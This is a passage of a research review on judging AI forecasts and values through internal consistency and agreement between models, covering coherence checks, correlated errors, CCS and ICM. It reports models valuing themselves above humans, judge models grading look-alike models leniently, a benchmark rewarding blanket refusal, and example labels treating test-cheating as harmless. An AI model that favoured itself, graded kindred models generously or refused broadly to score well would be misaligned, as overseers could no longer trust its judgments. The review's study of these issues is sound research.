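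The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. But the most coherent model was about 100 times as coherent as the least, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in coherence but only 32 in accuracy, so most of the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Memory may also have inflated the correlation, because some of the models' training data extended past the dates they were forecasting. A model that remembered how a share had performed would be both coherent and accurate without forecasting.

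Andrews and Sarkar also found that a model's coherence depends heavily on how the questions are asked. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, became less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. The model's incoherence almost disappeared when one prompt contained all 14 questions, presumably because it could make the numbers add up as it wrote them. Asking related questions together may therefore test little more than whether a model can do arithmetic.

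The same model also estimated single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead. Its guaranteed losses were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 per unit staked, so it was about as coherent at ten years as at two. However, its accuracy at ten years can't be measured until the 2030s.

Some consistency checks are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks, one of which tests whether a model gives bitcoin passing $220,000 a lower probability than bitcoin passing $200,000.

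Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, also used consistency to compare people. They asked forecasters extra questions that were logically related to the ones of interest, adjusted each person's answers to make them consistent, and gave more weight to people whose original answers had been more consistent. The weighted forecasts were up to 30% better than a simple average. This method works without an answer key if people who contradict themselves also tend to know less. But it only shifts weight between members of the group, so an error they all make stays in the result.

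### Making a forecaster consistent

If consistent forecasters are better, removing a forecaster's contradictions might improve it. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to try this. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, and gets GPT-4o-mini's answers to both. It then calculates the consistent probabilities a trader would use to profit from those answers, and returns the one for the original question.

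The system's answers can still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system combines each answer with the next and returns about 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase, which still disagree. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times.

GPT-4o-mini became more consistent on the checks that the system targeted, especially negation. It did not reliably improve on any other check, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues call these runs preliminary and tried only three of the ten checks because applying the system repeatedly is expensive.

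This is compatible with the theorem that repairing an inconsistency always lowers the total penalty over all the related answers, because ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one of those answers. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%, although the second can't be more likely than the first. The nearest consistent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. If the right answers were 0.40 and 0.30, the repair would improve the second forecast but worsen the first, which was already correct.

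Something similar happened in their own data. They tested GPT-5.1, with access to web search, on 1,587 questions from a public forecasting benchmark. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their negations, and the average squared amount by which a pair missed a total of 1 was 0.047. The nearest consistent forecast for a question is the average of the model's direct answer and the answer that its forecast for the negation implies. The penalty for an average of two forecasts is the average of their penalties minus a quarter of the squared gap between them, so repairing only these pairs would give a score of about

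(0.152 + 0.176) / 2 − 0.047 / 4 = 0.152.

The negations would improve from 0.176 to 0.152. The original questions would stay where they were.

Yuan and colleagues also compared several ways of repairing forecasts for larger groups of about seven related questions. The most successful used a smaller model trained on questions whose outcomes were known. It took all of GPT-5.1's forecasts for a group, along with the reasoning behind them, and produced new forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The table shows changes in the Brier score on the original questions and in how badly the forecasts broke the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Negative numbers are improvements.

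| Method | Brier score | Rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| Telling GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own answers | +4.0% | −100% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction had little effect on accuracy or reduced it. Removing the consistency reward made no detectable difference to the trained model's accuracy, but removing GPT-5.1's reasoning eliminated most of the improvement. So the improvement seems to have come from weighing the evidence behind conflicting forecasts.

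Inconsistency may also do less harm than the theory of guaranteed losses suggests. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence that people who break rules of coherence end up worse off, for example in money or health, and found little. An inconsistent forecaster is only guaranteed to lose money if someone places bets with her that exploit her contradictions. The lack of evidence for harm is compatible with Karvetski and colleagues' result, because contradictions can be a sign that a forecaster knows little without harming her much.

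### Contradictions as a warning

Consistency checks may be more useful for deciding which of a single model's answers to distrust. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models with the expected-evidence rule, on problems that had exact answers. In one, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one of them, the Gazette, is careful or careless. The correct chance that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

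0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. In all seven models, questions with bigger gaps between the two tended to have bigger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The direct answer was on average about two to five times as far from the truth when the gap was large as when it was small.

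Part of this is unavoidable, as Potash points out. If two answers to the same question are far apart, they cannot both be close to the truth. The reverse does not follow. When the two answers of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash almost agreed, its direct answer was still wrong by an average of 0.41 in log-odds, which is about the difference between 50% and 60%. (In some of the problems, words such as "usually" replaced the numbers, so part of that error comes from how the model read them.)

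No single rule for choosing between clashing answers worked for every model. When a model's answers clashed, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Without an answer key, no one could have known this about either model. Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings and found that part of the gap persisted for four of the seven models, including Gemini and Haiku.

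### Errors that repeat

In the opposite case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so inconsistency can't reveal the error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's preferred answer to a quiz question and drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Such errors are a form of systematic bias, as in the earlier polling example.

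Tan and colleagues counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors, which repeated questions cannot reveal, therefore made up a greater share of the larger models' mistakes. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in today's much more capable models.

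They then tested four error detectors on four models and two question sets. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers all the models and question sets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
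| The model's own verdict on whether the answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| How much the meaning varies between repeated answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Cross-model probe | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

The detector that relies on consistency was among the best at finding ordinary errors and the worst at finding self-consistent ones. This was almost inevitable, because self-consistent errors are by definition the ones that don't vary. Correct answers sometimes do vary, so this kind of detector can do worse than guessing when the errors are self-consistent.

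The last row shows Tan and colleagues' own method. They give the first model's answer to a second model, train a classifier on the second model's internal activity as it processes the answer, and combine this classifier's output with that of the first model's classifier. Adding a second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In one test with a larger second model, the best combination used none of the first model's internal activity.

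The cross-model probe would be hard to use on predictions about long reflection because both classifiers learn from answers already marked right or wrong. The ranges in the table come from testing classifiers on a different set of quiz questions from the one they were trained on. Classifiers generally did better when trained and tested on the same set. Questions about what people would conclude after a century of thought differ from trivia and science questions much more than those differ from each other.

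### Consistency in a model's own values

Researchers have also used consistency to judge the values that models express, for which there may be no answer key. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) present consistency as a measure of value alignment. They made about 115,000 pairs of opposing prompts from Wikipedia's accounts of public controversies. For example, they asked each model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers and, in a separate prompt, why it believes that sweatshops are a necessary part of economic development. A model scores well if it expresses the same view in both answers and badly if it argues whichever side it was given. On a scale from 0 to 100, three of the four Claude models tested scored between 66 and 69, while the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 19.

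A low score may mean that a model has no settled values, or only that it follows instructions. High scores are also ambiguous, because the benchmark counts refusing both prompts as complete agreement. A model that refused everything would score 100 without expressing any values, much as a forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes most of the probability checks. The highest scorer, Claude Haiku 3.5, refused 30% of the prompts.

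Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score highly while favouring values that many people consider undesirable. They see the benchmark's neutrality as an advantage, since people disagree about which values are right. But this means the score measures how stable a model's values are, not whether they are good or whether anyone would endorse them on reflection.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models many choices between pairs of outcomes. The more capable the model, the better its choices fitted a utility function, which puts all outcomes on a single scale of value. Some models, however, valued themselves above humans. If those results are right, greater consistency did not make the values more acceptable, and it might make them harder to dismiss as noise.

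Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the consistency, arguing that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices and that the real test is whether the same values carry over to new cases. They turned 100 of the original outcomes into ladders of seven versions, each better than the last. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, such as saving an alligator from death. As the person's happiness increases, a model should never become less likely to choose it over saving the alligator. Yet GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to do so at two points on the ladder, according to MINT Lab's summary of the study, also titled *Incoherent Values?*.

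On average, only 59.5% of these comparisons moved in the right direction at every step, even though the models correctly identified the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time. Larger models were not always more consistent. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's.

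The test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. A more lenient test found a reliable upward trend in 77% of the comparisons, so the models' preferences were far from random. Ajayi and colleagues showed that these preferences are less orderly than the earlier study suggested, but they did not show that the models lack preferences.

The strict test can also be too lenient. It requires only that the chance of choosing an outcome never fall as the outcome improves, so a model whose choice never changes passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict score, 80.1%, but the lowest score on the test for an upward trend, 58%. Averaged over all the ladders, its choices barely changed from the worst version to the best. Its strict score may therefore be high partly because its choices depended little on how good the outcome was.

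The models did worst on religion and personal freedom and best on questions about saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, some of the inconsistency accurately reflects what people think, and a model could remove it by adopting one side's view.

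## What does agreement between different models show?

Suppose ten models from ten companies all predict that very long reflection would lead most UK adults to back a ban on factory farming. This seems like better evidence than the same prediction from one model ten times, but the witness calculation showed that the models are like Lewis's independent witnesses only if their errors are independent, given what reflection would produce. Models from different companies can still share a mistake if they learned it from the same books.

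### How many sources ten models amount to

Suppose each of n models estimates a percentage, and the errors of each have the same variance, s². Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two models, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average error is then

(n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²) / n² = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The first term comes from each model's own variance, and the second from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing a model with another. If the errors were independent, the variance would be s²/n. So n correlated models give an average only as precise as that of

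n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten models with r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of them can reach 2, because the formula never exceeds 1/r.

Even this estimate is too high if the models share a constant bias. A correlation measures how errors vary around their average, so it ignores an error that every model makes to the same degree on every question. Suppose ten models share a bias of 20 points upward on every question, and each also has an independent random error, typically 10 points. Then r is 0, and the formula counts the models as ten independent sources. Averaging their answers reduces the random error to about 3 points, but the 20-point bias remains however many models are added, just as it does when averaging repeated runs of one biased model.

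*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both effects on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that may span many powers of ten. Estimates from different models had errors that correlated at 0.59, so 30 of them counted as 1.65. In three of four sets of results, pooling 14 or 15 models reduced their bias by a factor of between 1.00 and 1.04, which is to say hardly at all. Biases that varied independently from model to model would have shrunk by a factor of nearly 4. (The remaining set did better, with 1.65 against a possible 2.83.)

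### Measured on questions with answers

Two good models often agree simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong option. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

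The random baseline is a little unfair because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two solvers with nothing in common might choose the same wrong answer. But shared errors mislead anyone counting votes, whatever their cause.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average pick the same wrong answer more often than two average models do, by about 5 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and about 13 on Helm.

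Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions, so they have to agree more than that before the agreement means anything. The basic formula is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

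which gives 0.5 if these two models agree on 91%. Goel and colleagues refined it to use the probabilities that models assign to each option and to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. The more capable the models, the more alike their mistakes.

This affects models that grade other models' work. In the same study, nine judge models without an answer key gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

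Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with a known answer. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent sources. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an error correlation of only 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent sources. But they were much less accurate individually, and their majority vote was also much less accurate than that of the three leading models. The effective number of sources describes how much a group's agreement adds to what one member already provides, so a группa with a lower number may still be more reliable if its members are more accurate.

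Forecasting is closer to predicting reflection. On 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people, so three people would count as roughly 1.9 to 2.5. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The comparison with people allows for this only if the human figures come from similar questions.

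A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Agreement about morals

The evidence on moral questions is thinner. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of US adults. Most models gave more weight than the public did to concerns that liberals tend to stress, and less to concerns that conservatives tend to stress. The gap grew with capability at every major provider, although the providers differed from one another. The paper describes its results as preliminary because it used few questions. *Do Large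 Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found a similar lean. Its models tended to treat moral topics as more acceptable, and as more widely agreed on between countries, than international surveys show.

A shared lean of this kind is an error if the task is to report what people think today, but it is not obviously an error if the task is to predict what they would endorse after long reflection. Reflection might move most people in that direction, or the models might have uniform drift. The models would agree in either case, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

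Predictors can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) collected judgments on 500 moral cases from people and from models, along with the reasons for each. The models often reached the majority's verdict but cited harm, respect, promise-keeping, desert and other reasons in different proportions than people did. This matters for predicting what people would think on reflection, because new facts and arguments act on their reasons. Suppose Maria condemns pig farms only because pigs suffer there, and a model attributes her view to respect for animals. The model predicts her verdicts correctly until someone designs a farm where pigs don't suffer. Maria may then change her mind, and the model will predict that she won't. Ten models could all make this mistake while agreeing with Maria, and with each other, about every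 farm that exists now.

### Where shared blind spots come from

Most large models have read much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping collections of web pages, such as those derived from the Common Crawl archive, as well as similar designs and a common training task, predicting the next word. If an argument about animals appears nowhere in that text, every model lacks it for the same reason. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gathered 12,000 answers about the world's writing systems from four competing developers' models. The models' rates of false attribution deviated in much the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.91. Quirks of each company's training would have produced a different pattern in each model.

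Models are also trained on each other's output. Good text is scarce, so developers use existing models to generate more, and according to *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), the new models inherit and amplify the biases of the models that produced it. When the process is repeated, rare content disappears first. This is a problem for a model meant to predict what people would conclude on reflection, because an argument that eventually changes everyone's mind may start out rare. Generating the text with several models helps less than it might, because leading models often give very similar answers even to open-ended questions, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found.

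The later stages of training, in which developers reward the answers they prefer, may add to the similarity. Goel and colleagues found that the trend with capability was stronger in instruction-tuned models. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three open-weight models with one common reward-based method, the correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so that method by itself does not seem to be the cause.

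The developers' choice of whose preferences to reward may matter more than the method they use. Delphi, an early system for moral judgment, learned from 1.75 million human judgments, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most came from educated crowd workers in the United States. If several companies recruit reviewers from one culture, their models will tend to pick up that culture's omissions. Hiring more reviewers from that culture to check the results would not help, because they would probably overlook the same things.

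Nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and listed several possible explanations that it could not distinguish with its data. Question difficulty can produce shared errors, since everyone gets hard questions wrong, but it seems to explain little of the correlation between leading models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, that correlation barely changed on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

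### The speed of light

Sources with quite different designs can also converge on similar errors. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined past measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* (Jeng) describes Henrion and Fischhoff's graph for light as showing results that cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error margins away. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) gives the figures for one of these jumps. The last column compares each figure with 299,792.5 km/s, the value adopted in 1957.

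| Result | Speed in km/s | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | −16.5 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 |

Anderson's and Hüttel's results each missed the true value by between one and about two times their stated margins, which is not unusual. Raymond Birge made the serious mistake when he reviewed the measurements and combined them. He took their agreement as a reason for a margin of only 4 km/s, but his value was off by 16 km/s.

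Birge later recalled that eight results, from six investigators using four entirely different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their margins of error would suggest. Different methods have different faults, so he would not have expected the faults to shift every result in the same direction by the same amount. His explanation was that a new apparatus at first gives results far from the accepted value, and the investigator looks for faults and corrects them until the result comes close to that value. "Then he stops!" The methods were independent, but investigators decided when to stop looking for faults based on what others had found.

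Yudkowsky warned about designers who keep revising a model until its output looks acceptable. If ten teams worked this way and had similar ideas of what sounds wise, they could produce similar models from very different starting points.

### Disagreement as evidence

Two models that disagree cannot both be right, just as two inconsistent answers from one model cannot. If one model assigns a probability of 0.70 to majority support after long reflection and another assigns 0.18, at least one of them is 0.26 or more away from the best available forecast, whatever that forecast is.

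Disagreement can also help to locate errors. Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feeds one model's answer to a second model and measures how low a probability the second model assigns to its words. A low probability suggests that the answer may be wrong, even if the first model was confident. Unlike the cross-model probe discussed earlier, this method needs no training on answers labelled right or wrong. Agreement is also useful when the models' errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a vote among independently trained models can pick out correct solutions to reasoning problems better than models built to grade reasoning step by step. According to its analysis, whether this works depends on the models' errors having low correlation.

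Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to how much their errors overlap. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large one from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage of checking added 10.0 points of accuracy where its errors overlapped least with those of the judge it replaced, and 3.0 where they overlapped most. The study covers only six set-ups and presents this as an observation, not a law. The useful difference was between a model that tended to avoid definite verdicts and one that tended to give them.

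Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is right. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to decide where human experts should spend their time, and the experts then decide which label is correct.

### Why measuring shared error takes known answers

A tester can measure how far models err together by asking them questions with known answers, several times each, and recording every error and its direction. The correlation between the models' errors gives r, and the average signed error shows any bias common to all the models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares each pair's agreement with a baseline estimated from the other models in the study, to allow for tempting wrong options.

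Two models can agree because they share knowledge or because they share errors, and a tester who sees only their outputs can't tell which without the correct answers. Suppose two models agree on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Each might be wrong on 5 questions, with no overlap, so that both are 95% accurate and their errors have a correlation of −0.05. Or both might be wrong on the same 30 questions, and each wrong alone on 5 others, so that both are 65% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.78.

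The answer key can contain some errors. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 10% of theirs, their estimate of r rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But the key does need to cover the right subject, because correlations can differ even between similar datasets. In the same study, the errors of three Gemini models correlated at 0.42 on one dataset and 0.32 on another, though both datasets were versions of the same task, choosing the better response.

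The closest we can come to checking models' predictions about reflection is to test the models on how people's views changed during an actual assembly. If ten models all misjudge those changes in the same direction, their agreement about a century of reflection deserves little weight. Unrelated errors about assemblies would be some reason to take their agreement more seriously, but the models could still share an error about longer reflection, since they may have learned about it from the same few books.

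## Which coherent answer does a search without labels find?

A model sometimes gives a false answer even though it contains the information needed for a true one, for example because it is reproducing a common misconception. True answers have to be coherent, so some researchers have tried to find them without an answer key by searching inside a single model for a coherent set of answers. But a model can contain many coherent sets of answers, most of them wrong, so something other than coherence has to determine which one the search returns.

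### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known early method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS has four steps.

1. Take a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and answer each one both "Yes" and "No". The two versions form a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, but the method has no information about which is which.
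2. Run both versions through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This removes the most obvious difference between them, which is the last word.
4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. The researcher reads this number as the probability that the statement is true.

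Let p⁺ be the probe's number for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its number for the "No" version. Training makes the average of the following loss as small as possible:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Neither term uses the correct answers. The first, for consistency, is the negation check again. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would pass it, so the second term encourages confidence with a penalty that shrinks as the smaller of the two numbers approaches 0. The penalty is 0.25 for answers of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for answers of 0.9 and 0.1.

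The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that gets everything backwards has the same loss. Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, though they also describe how questions containing "and" could in principle show which reading is right.

The hope was that few features of a text other than its truth would fit these requirements, and the first results were encouraging. Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%.

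Burns and colleagues also tried a technique that ignores consistency and sorts the pairs along the direction in which their activations differ most. It scored 70.1%, almost as much as CCS, a result that was harder to reconcile with the idea behind CCS.

### Any yes-or-no feature fits

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth at all. Their first theorem concerns any feature h that gives each question a 1 or a 0. It could be whether the correct answer is yes, or whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

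p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

The consistency term is then (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence term, min(h, 1 − h)², is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1. The loss can't be negative, so no probe can do better. A probe that outputs "yes" for every question with an even number of letters and "no" for the rest therefore has the same loss as one that is always right.

Real probes give numbers between 0 and 1, and the second theorem covers these. Choose any pattern of yes and no answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the pattern, replace both of its numbers with 1 minus those numbers. The new probe gives exactly the chosen pattern and has the same loss as the old one. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" misses a total of 1 by 0.1, and so does one that gives 0.1 and 0.8. (The theorem uses a corrected confidence term, which treats a number near 1 the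 same as a number near 0. The original slightly favours low numbers.)

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. The CCS probe is a very simple formula, so it can only pick up features that the activations represent in a simple way, and the number of letters in a question may not be one of them. Which of these features the probe learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason why these should favour truth.

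### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In experiments on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the probe had to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Half the prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana", and the rest ended with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Two simpler unsupervised methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS did so perfectly in a substantial share of its 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

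No real dataset would contain anything so odd, so the next experiment added an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, then said that she thought the review was positive, or that she thought it was negative, again at random. The methods now predicted what Alice thought and did badly on the reviews themselves. (Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not have represented her opinion as such. They could have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one before it.)

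In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a short text, and the prompt did not give Alice's answer. It showed only that she had answered earlier questions correctly except when the topic was a company, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted that she would follow the same pattern again. These probes were wrong about companies but right about most other topics, so testing them only on the other topics would not have revealed the problem. The simpler methods mostly avoided this error.

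A classifier trained on correct answers worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer, but something else stood out more. Small changes in wording changed what stood out. On questions about common misconceptions, telling the model to interpret each question literally raised the accuracy of the unsupervised methods. However, there is no principled way to choose the wording without an answer key.

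These models are now several years old, and the one trained to follow instructions was already more resistant. Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes followed it. More consistency rules might also exclude features like bananas and sheds. But Farquhar and colleagues expected the problem with Alice to persist, because predicting text well requires representing what other people believe. The beliefs of a political group, a religion or a famous person can satisfy every rule that knowledge satisfies.

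### Internal coherence maximization

Later methods therefore require more than the absence of contradiction. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels in which a model can predict each one from the others. This matches the coherentists' idea of coherence as mutual support.

ICM starts with a base model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Given a list of claims, it searches for the set of true and false labels with the highest score, where

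score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each label when that label is hidden and all the others are shown. α sets how much this sum counts relative to contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Each claim must have the opposite label from its reverse, which leaves four possible sets of labels. One set labels honesty and cheating as more harmless, another labels lying and correct code that way, and a model would find these mixtures hard to predict. The other two sets are exact opposites, one favoring honesty and correct code and the other favoring lying and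 cheating. Both are equally consistent, but the model finds the first more likely because people seldom call lying harmless in the text it learned from.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It begins with about eight random labels, then picks a claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. It fixes any contradictions this causes and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. Researchers can then train the model on the resulting labels.

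The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues at first suspected a mistake and repeated the work with all the correct answers removed from the files. The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained on ICM's labels, Llama 3.1 models trained on external labels, and a CCS probe.

| Task | ICM's labels | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
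| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

ICM beat the outside labels for the third task, which came from individual crowd workers. On the fourth task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, it did as well as a version trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

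Wen and colleagues then built a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The model had to choose the better poem, and the correct answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. Labels that follow this rule never contradict each other, and anyone who has spotted the rule can predict each label from the rest. ICM still did no better than guessing, because the model's existing predictions about which poems are good gave no special weight to the sun. They conclude that the method can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model.

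Two other tests also suggest that the model's expectations do most of the work. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, because the search corrected them as it went along. Removing the penalty for contradictions did little harm on that task either. (It was essential for comparing replies, where the search otherwise tended to give every claim the same label.)

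### The most predictable set of answers

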